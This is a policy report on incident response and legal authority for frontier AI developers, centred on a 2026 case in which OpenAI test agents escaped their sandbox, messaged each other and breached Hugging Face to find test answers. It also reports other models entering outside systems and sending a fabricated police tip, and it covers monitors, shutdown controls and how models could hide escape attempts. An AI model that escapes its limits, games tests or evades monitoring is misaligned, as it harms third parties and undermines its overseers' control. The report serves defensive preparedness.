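# Incident response preparedness for frontier AI developers, and legal authority arranged before a crisis

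## What incident response is, and why legal authority can run out during a crisis

Incident response is the work of containing a harmful event once someone has identified it, limiting the damage and restoring normal operations. Computer security teams have done this for decades, and US regulations require hospitals, many financial firms and nuclear plants to prepare for it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, started more recently. Their emergencies include theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), large-scale misuse of a model by customers, and break-ins by the developers' own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

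A developer in such an emergency needs both the technical means to act and legal authority, meaning a right or power under the law to take the action. An engineer who finds a stolen copy of a model on a stranger's server may be able to delete it in minutes, but doing so may be a crime. Some measures are open only to governments. Others become lawful once a customer, a supplier or a judge agrees, but getting that agreement can take longer than the emergency allows. Lawyers and security staff can work out many of these limits beforehand, while there is still time to write a contract clause or draft a court filing.

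### The stages of a response

The usual sequence in incident response is to prepare, detect, contain, recover and report. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted it from cybersecurity to AI models that are already in use. Preparation means listing the plausible threats, setting the triggers for action, writing down who decides, and agreeing on fallbacks with customers an interruption would harm, such as emergency services. Detection relies on usage logs, repeated testing of the live model and outside intelligence, including the press. To contain the problem, the developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone may query the model, remove a capability, prohibit a type of use, or shut the model down. Recovery means repairing the model, restoring service, and finding the root cause to improve the plan. Reporting is last in the list, but *Deployment corrections*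 places the first calls to authorities and customers in the same stage as containment.

Their paper illustrates the whole sequence with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists then reveal that a political opposition has used such agents to destabilize a small country's government, while other agents have been collecting trade secrets about US computer chips. The company's security team calls an emergency meeting, finds it already has a playbook for this type of event, and restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. It notifies customers, federal agencies and industry partners. It lifts the restriction several months later.

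The company in this story has authority throughout because it still runs the model, and customers can reach the model only through the company's own interface. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models controlled this way. They exclude models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on those. A developer would have much the same difficulty with a stolen model.

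People often use "incident response" interchangeably with two neighbouring activities, information sharing and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of six large AI companies, sets out the differences:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
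|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before any particular event | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Who | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company to a designated authority | Mainly the affected developer's own teams, with outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

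Suppose a developer notices that a customer has found a trick for extracting instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Blocking the account is response, notifying a regulator by the legal deadline is reporting, and describing the trick to a rival so that it can close the same gap is sharing. Each has its own legal difficulties. Sharing, for example, can raise antitrust problems, and the Frontier Model Forum built legal safeguards around the voluntary sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The Forum warns that companies will tell each other less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties, and that a duty to report does not by itself create any capacity to respond. Its members would bear most of those duties, so its preference for narrow definitions and longer deadlines is partly self-interested. But its point about capacity is sound, because a developer can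 report a theft to a regulator on time even when nobody is able to stop it.

### Three kinds of serious incident

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), by officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, divides incidents into two categories. The first is attacks on an AI system, such as model theft or the poisoning of training data. The second is harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. For questions of legal authority, it helps to divide the second category by whether a customer or the developer's own agent causes the harm.

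Theft of model weights is the hardest kind of incident to reverse. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer, who can't stop them by suspending an account or switching off a server. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a scenario in which a foreign state takes the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. It concludes that the US government would have few options afterwards, and therefore focuses mostly on prevention. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment written for governments, reported no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one since. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consistently reported that foreign states were actively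 targeting American AI capabilities.

Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights. A company that distills a rival's model queries it in bulk and trains its own model on the answers, without holding the weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both called this "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. For the developer, it is closer to misuse, because the copying passes through accounts that the developer can find and close.

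Misuse by customers also includes crimes by criminals and state hackers who use ordinary accounts. A single developer may see only a small part of such a crime. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organizations, based on information from the security firm CrowdStrike. The attacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then used Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. If that account is right, Anthropic's logs would have covered only the search for places to sell the data.

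When a developer's agents exceed their limits, the developer is responding to an intrusion that came from its own machines. In the leading case, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (reported by Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, July 2026). The developer can stop the agents because it runs them. But much of the evidence, and all of the damage to be repaired, is on computers that belong to someone else, and the developer needs the owner's consent to access them.

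### Four answers to a proposed action

The law may permit a step that the response team proposes, forbid it, allow it only with someone's consent or a court order, or require it. After a household burglary, for example, the victim may change the locks but may not break into a suspect's house to look for the missing goods. The victim may search a neighbour's shed if the neighbour agrees, and the police may search the suspect's house if a judge issues a warrant. If the burglar took a gun, several US states require the owner to report the loss.

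The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer intrusion, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to knowingly damage one by sending it code or commands. Some victims can also sue under the Act. It exempts the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for a private victim who breaks into an attacker's machine.

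A single theft of weights could produce all four answers within a day. Suppose staff at a US developer see a large file leaving the network and cut the connection, which they may do because the company owns the network. Part of the file has already reached a server that the thief rents from an American cloud provider. The developer cannot lawfully enter that server, but the provider may be able to suspend the account under its own terms, and a court may be able to order it to preserve the data. The thief then moves the copy to a machine abroad. Accessing that machine would probably violate both the CFAA and the other country's law, even if the developer clearly owns the weights. Meanwhile, the discovery may have started the deadline for a mandatory report. Some industries must respond to incidents as well as report them. O'Brien and colleagues cite the US health-privacy rule that requires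 hospitals and insurers to mitigate the known harmful effects of a security incident as far as practicable.

A company's own powers come from ownership, contract, the courts and internal delegation. Ownership covers its servers, credentials and running models, which it may disconnect unless it has agreed not to. Contracts decide what it may do to customers and suppliers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include a clause in customer agreements that allows emergency restrictions. Without one, a developer might have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and breaking its contract with a customer such as an electricity company. Courts can extend a company's reach by ordering other people to act, but only people within the court's jurisdiction, and only after a judge has had time to read the papers. Internal delegation determines which employees may exercise these rights,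 including outside working hours. O'Brien and colleagues leave the division of authority to each developer, but they want the plan to state which restrictions happen automatically, who can order the rest, and who takes over if senior staff can't be reached. They offer Toyota's production line as one model, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

Government powers come from other sources. An agency can give a company a binding order only if a statute, or a rule made under one, lets it. To search private premises or computers for evidence, investigators ordinarily need a warrant, which a judge grants for a particular place on a showing of probable cause. When the president declares a national emergency, the declaration activates only special powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on a dangerously fast-improving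 model and secure its weights within 48 hours of the warning signs, and some official would need a legal basis for that halt. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that would provide one. According to Transformer's summary, their Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The executive branch already had some power to act, since a federal order had taken two Anthropic models offline the month before. But a bill of this kind would give officials a power designed for the purpose, so they would not have to adapt one from another field during an emergency.

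### How the idea developed

The 2023 paper on deployment corrections included two of the legal arrangements, the customer clause and the advance grant of decision-making authority, though it treated both mainly as matters of good management. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined the federal government's preparedness using three scenarios: loss of control over an AI system that accelerates its own development, theft of model weights by a foreign power, and the design of biological weapons with a model whose weights the developer had published. They found no mention of AI risks in the government's National Preparedness Report. Their recommendations included written plans with defined triggers, regular emergency drills, a hotline with trained staff, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. They based part of their case on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which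 President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then tasked NIST with bringing AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon presented early work on this at a workshop in May 2026. They proposed separate workstreams for attacks on AI systems and for misuse and malfunction, and asked participants whether existing guidance was sufficient.

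Two months later, in an agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues wrote that several kinds of incident fall largely outside existing response frameworks, including model theft and misalignment incidents (in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend). They called for playbooks and for exercises that establish who has the authority to take disruptive steps such as isolating a system. The more than 20 experts who contributed to the agenda's priorities ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, a score that combines importance with the effort required and the attention a problem already receives, but not among the ten most important areas. The high score therefore reflects neglect and fairly low effort more than importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though the conflicts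 it describes mostly concern testing, auditing and the oversight of agents. Federal practices published in October 2026 have since begun to fill the gap in response frameworks.

Much less is publicly known about what the companies rehearse. Curi reported in Axios on October 9, 2026, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event. They expected the event to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water, and many industry insiders thought it would come within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises but said the company does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

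According to Curi, the planning focuses on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws they would turn to after the attack. She does not mention any rehearsal of what a company could lawfully do during it. Her report is about politics and relies largely on unnamed insiders, and companies have good reason to keep operational plans private, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody has prepared.

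## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two models with reduced safeguards. They escaped their hacking test through an unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software, and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The last agent action Hugging Face recovered dates from July 13. OpenAI took another week to realize that the agents were its own.

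Most of the public evidence about the response comes from the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from July 16, when the company did not yet know who had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR (2026) says the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI is therefore the main source on what its staff knew and decided.

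### From the first alert to the shutdown

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test whose agents are misusing the internal software service. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of the service, takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials. | 8 days |
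| July 7 | Hacking tests resume, using a rebuilt service. | 2 days |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face production server (04:38) and later run commands on one (16:07). | 4 days |
| July 13 | The last intruder action that Hugging Face recovered takes place (14:14). | 2 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has reported it to law enforcement. | 3 days |
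| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. | 1 day |
| July 19 | A new alert (12:03) leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests (17:37). | 2 days |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence and find they are probably investigating the same incident. | 1 day |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. | 1 day |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped. | 2 days |
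| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. | 2 days |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. | 4 days |

The intruders were active on Hugging Face's production systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected them "earlier this week", so the alarm probably didn't reach a person until Monday or later. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. Its later forensic summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions and begins on July 9 because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's infrastructure.

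OpenAI then took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to connect it with its own agents. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Reuters reported that the companies did not communicate until around July 20, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. OpenAI's report mentions earlier contact on July 17, but that was a customer's enquiry about its own data. The July 19 alert was triggered by agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by Hugging Face's disclosure.

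The connection emerged almost by accident, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its evidence. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, one of Hugging Face's founders said the company had suspected a frontier developer and believed there was no malice.

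Agreeing on security contacts in advance might have saved the two companies some of those four days. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by July 17, a security contact at OpenAI could have recognized it at once. But a victim who shares such details would be handing evidence to a possible suspect during a police investigation. Two companies could address this beforehand by agreeing which technical details each may send the other (server names, account names, fingerprints of stolen credentials) and promising to use them only to identify and stop an attack.

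### Why OpenAI was slow to stop its own agents

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to stop the tests. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages in the software service and reaching the internet when they should not have. Responders found the messages again on June 27. Yet OpenAI says that, at the time of the July 5 discovery, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication meant. OpenAI closed the specific flaws it had found, and tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again in the first minutes of July 8.

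IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes missed signs and significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report similarly. Some of this criticism relies on hindsight, because a port scan is roughly what one would expect during a hacking test. The July 5 finding is harder to excuse, since administrator control over a shared service is not a normal result of any test.

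The on-call staff of June 27 could evidently advise on whether the run should continue, but they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed that default for the most serious alerts from its new monitoring of models' written reasoning. The teams on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that states who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It began this work before the federal guidance of October. *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026), by the law firm Thompson Coburn, similarly argues that before an agent starts acting, someone must be responsible for the decision to stop it.

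OpenAI estimated afterward that the monitoring, had it existed in July, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to be willing to act on the page, and the June alert had already reached a person.

Even after July 20, OpenAI took five days to stop all training and use of the model and nine days to find the last version. OpenAI describes no legal obstacle to any of these steps. It is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that responders in July had to find each piece of work separately.

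The agents had also left files in an account belonging to a customer of an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI arranged what it calls a controlled process to preserve and remove the files. It could not safely have deleted them using the leaked login the agents had found, because using the login again would have been access without the account owner's permission.

### The models that refused to help

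Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, which it does not name. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The work then took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

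OpenAI already had a program for this type of user, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders wider use of its models for security work. OpenAI's (2026) public statement, issued on July 21 and later updated, shows that the company admitted Hugging Face to the program only after the breach. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders facing a frontier model need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes". Vetting a new applicant that quickly is hard, particularly if an intruder may control the applicant's accounts.

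An agreement signed before July could have avoided the refusal. It would need to name the accounts and staff allowed to submit live attack material, and commit the provider to relaxing its filters for them. It should also give them a person to call at any hour when a request is blocked. The defender would want terms on how long the provider keeps the data and who may read it, since attack logs contain working passwords. The two sides would also have to test the arrangement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attacker material. A company can check this in advance by submitting the logs of an old intrusion.

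*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to reason about how early such access must come. In its model, capable attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute for a restricted AI model. Each group obtains substitutes at a constant rate, and restricting the model gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders' rate. The paper's baseline assumes rates of 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey stresses that restriction may still be the better policy because it deters less capable criminals.

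Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish setting it up before the attackers get a substitute and before any public release. If defenders complete the set-up at rate μ, and public release comes after a time τ, the probability that they are ready first is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With the baseline rate for attackers and a six-month head start, a defender that needs a month on average is ready first about 93 percent of the time, and one that needs a year about 32 percent. In July the attackers had effectively no wait, because their developer was running them with reduced safeguards, so only a defender whose access already worked could have matched them.

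Under an access agreement, a company may also send evidence of an intrusion to the party responsible for it. Had Hugging Face used an OpenAI model, it would have sent such evidence to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own infrastructure, which protects against both this problem and refusals. A company that lacks the computers to run such a model will depend more on the access agreement.

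### Could OpenAI be liable for the break-in?

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the conduct would probably have violated the CFAA if a human had done it. But the Act's intrusion offences require intentional access, and no employee directed the agents to Hugging Face. The firm also sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law, which may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system that goes on to hack.

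Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that the existing US statute could support a prosecution. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. OpenAI told highly capable models to exploit vulnerabilities, removed safeguards and left them an indirect link to the internet, which a prosecutor could call reckless. But the provision's wording still requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. A prosecutor would therefore have to persuade a court that the agents' purpose counts as OpenAI's, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

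They rely on two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Schneier, a security expert, asks how OpenAI's case differs from Morris's, which was also an experiment that escaped. The main difference is that Morris deliberately released his program onto the network, as Porsche deliberately sent its update, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

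The legal news site Above the Law takes the opposite view from Cohen and colleagues. It compares the test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is no crime, and points out that developers normally lower safeguards when they measure hacking ability. The comparison fits less well given the earlier alerts, because OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that someone else controlled the service that managed its agents' access to software. That would help show that OpenAI knew the risk, but it would not show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

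A recent civil ruling bears on whether the access in this breach was OpenAI's. According to lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026), the court in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity held on the facts that when an AI agent helps a user navigate a website, the user is the one accessing it. They add that much may depend on whether the user's device or the AI system itself communicates with the other company's servers. OpenAI's own staff, not an outside user, started the test, and its own systems ran the agents. This reasoning would therefore make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the access was someone else's, but it leaves the question of intent open.

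An executive order of June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues, whose firm sells advice on such cases, conclude that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated, since the order can raise a case's priority but can't change what prosecutors must prove.

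Civil claims are more plausible. But a victim can recover under the CFAA only for harm caused by a violation, so the problem of intent applies here too. A negligence claim avoids that problem. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault) if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Another academic, Anat Lior, thinks courts can often infer fault from circumstances without examining how the model works, as they might when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, also raises possible intellectual-property claims, because the agents downloaded private code and data and posted some of it publicly.

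### "The AI did it", and the cost of saying what happened

AB 316, a California law signed in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defence to such a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. The law firm Baker Botts considers that the defence was always doubtful and that AB 316 mostly codifies what courts would have concluded.

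If Hugging Face sued in California for the cost of rebuilding its servers, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could argue that the flaw in the software service was unknown, that the escape was unforeseeable, and that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed. Hugging Face would reply, with OpenAI's own technical report as its best evidence, that OpenAI had seen agents misuse the same service in May, June and early July.

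Liability can discourage candour, because the facts that help other companies prevent the next escape also help a plaintiff show that the last one was foreseeable. OpenAI's statement of July 21 credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention the June 27 or July 5 alerts. Reuters later reported earlier warning signs, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked. The technical report, published 36 days after the statement, did mention the alerts. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

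None of this shows that lawyers withheld the facts. OpenAI's investigation included a review of millions of model runs, which takes time, and the August report is unusually frank. The report also mentions outside experts retained to assist OpenAI's counsel, an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigation's findings out of court. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) want customers to trust developers more if they publish such incidents, which would offset some of the legal risk of disclosure. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every reduction in safeguards, since a documented risk assessment can help defeat a charge of recklessness, though the same record could harm a company that documented a danger and went ahead anyway.

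A developer can reduce the conflict by sending the first notice separately, before it explains why its controls failed. The owner of a breached system needs to know quickly which credentials the agents took, when they entered and which accounts they used, but can wait for that explanation. If counsel approves a short technical form in advance, staff can send the first notice without negotiating every sentence.

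### When the victim has not noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left test environments connected to the internet. The company discovered this by reviewing old test records after OpenAI's announcement, and two of the three organizations had not noticed.

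In such cases, how soon the victim learns of the access depends on how quickly the developer reports it. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18. OpenAI knew about the access in August but didn't notify the Australian government until September 10, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI made its admission at a hearing in October. By comparison, it contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the Hugging Face credentials.

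Apart from any legal duty to report, OpenAI could have committed in advance to notifying the owner of any outside system within, say, 72 hours of finding evidence that its agents had entered it without permission. For a discovery in August, the deadline would have fallen between August 4 and September 3, one to five weeks before OpenAI actually gave notice. The rule would not have shortened the delay between June 18 and August, when OpenAI had not yet detected the entry.

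Such a rule has to set a deadline that runs from the discovery of evidence of entry. If the deadline runs from proof of harm or the end of an investigation, staff can postpone the notice indefinitely in good faith. The rule should also name the employee who sends the notice and a substitute, and include a list of government contacts so that nobody has to work out which agency runs a portal. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and the recipient will then spend some hours checking and perhaps change passwords needlessly, but an agency that hears nothing can't check its records or warn the people in them.

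## What a response plan contains: the federal practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might exceed their limits. "Super intelligence", or SI, means AI here. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications. The NIST centre that tests frontier models, which helped write the practices, has also changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI.

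The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which describes the models in OpenAI's July tests. The document is not a guide to theft of weights by outsiders or misuse by customers, so a developer needs separate playbooks for those. NIST intends to address more of these incidents by updating its general incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part on misuse and malfunction.

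### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures, explicit or implicit, that set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of such an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An analysis in National Law Review sets out both definitions.

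Neither definition requires anyone to suffer harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold, defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. OpenAI's agents had probably crossed the federal threshold by late May, when they reached the internet from tests that should have kept them offline. They entered Hugging Face's servers more than six weeks later.

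A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments, unauthorized messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 and that nobody detected it for 72 days. That would plausibly be a control incident if nobody had instructed the model to contact the police.

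"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide a command in a web page, and an agent reading the page might obey it and email out a customer list. The agencies treat that email as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. They reserve the new term "control incident" for cases in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, since the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers cases in which an attacker has manipulated the system. The distinction also helps with repairs, because an agent that obeyed an attacker needs better protection from hostile text, while one that left its task unprompted may have a problem in its training.

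In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. His company sells protection to potential victims, but his objection has some merit. The owner of a breached system suffers the same damage in both cases, and the developer's staff often won't know at first which one it is. A plan should therefore begin with the same containment steps for both and leave the classification to the investigation. The classification matters later because a break-in may trigger a mandatory report, while sharing details of a control incident with CAISSI is voluntary. An agent that breaks into another company on its own initiative can count as both.

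### From preparation to restart

The ten practices follow the usual stages of incident response. For preparation, the agencies want developers to give agents only the access they need, use each machine only once where possible, and allow network connections only to approved addresses. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. They should also assess the risks before a training run or test, though one assessment may cover several runs. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leadership should be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts or resumes. Such approval would have meant little at OpenAI in early July, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board.

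Staff readiness means a way to score severity, regular drills, outside auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. In July, Hugging Face could have used such a channel to send the OpenAI server name it had found.

To detect incidents, a developer should define what each agent may do, monitor its reasoning and actions as well as the machines and network, and prevent the agent from accessing the monitoring records.

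Once an incident begins, the developer has to preserve evidence as well as stop the agents. The agencies ask for model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), test environments, network logs and actions that controls rejected, to the extent an investigation needs them. Preserving evidence is more important with AI systems because they may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident afterward, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a federal workshop held in May.

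The advice to preserve environments can conflict with the advice to use machines only once, since a single-use machine and the evidence on it are normally deleted when its task ends. A developer can solve this by building a shutdown tool that saves the machine's state before deleting anything. The agencies also want investigators to check important facts with people and with models from outside the model family that caused the incident. For some developers that could mean using a rival's model, which would require having terms in place for sending logs to the rival. A developer could avoid sending logs to a rival by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

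The shutdown policies should cover control failures and monitoring outages as well as unwanted behaviour. An agent that disables its monitor produces no further alerts, so the plan should treat the loss of monitoring as a reason to stop. Affected runs should shut down automatically and similar agents should pause. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services, so the developer must also revoke the credentials the agent has used and look for hidden ways back in.

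The developer's legal authority limits what the practices can cover. As TechRadar points out, they call for the developer to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If the developer's agent has stolen a password from a hospital's computer system, the developer can cut off the agent, but only the hospital can cancel the password.

Before a restart, the developer should rebuild from verified copies of the model and software, repair or report the flaws the agent used, test the monitors and shutdown tools, and record who accepted the remaining risk. It should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. A replay shows only whether the controls stop the old route, and might not have prevented the renewed escape at OpenAI on July 8. Capable agents may find another route, so the developer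 also has to test the controls against new attacks.

Incidents during training need extra care because the model is still learning. If a developer penalizes the model every time its written reasoning mentions escaping, the model might stop mentioning escape while still attempting it, which would make the next attempt harder to notice. The agencies call their alternative "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

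In the reporting stage, the developer notifies everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including the owners of systems used only to reach the final target. It shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams and makes any reports the law requires. It then voluntarily sends CAISSI and the NSA an account of what the agents did without permission and why. It also informs the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

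### Evidence, privilege and confidentiality

Companies typically keep security logs for about 90 days, which may be too short for incidents that surface late. When OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access, an agency with 90-day retention would have had six days left to save its records. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, 90-day logs from the time of the breach would have been gone. A May 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months, long enough to cover both delays, and retrievable for twelve. The memorandum binds only agencies and shortened the earlier federal retention periods, but Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* suggests it as a reference point for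 companies.

Keeping more evidence can conflict with duties to delete personal data. A deployed agent's logs may include customers' private files, and an agent that breaks into another company may bring back data its developer had no right to collect. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their deletion schedules, privacy duties and litigation holds (instructions to keep material relevant to a lawsuit) before an incident. The law leaves some room to keep evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, limits a person's right to erasure where a company needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, but a company would find it hard to justify keeping everything.

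A workable plan might let responders suspend automatic deletion only on the systems involved, restrict the saved material to investigators, and set a date for reviewing whether the company still needs it. Preserved weights need similar protection because a model that has just broken into other companies would be valuable to attackers.

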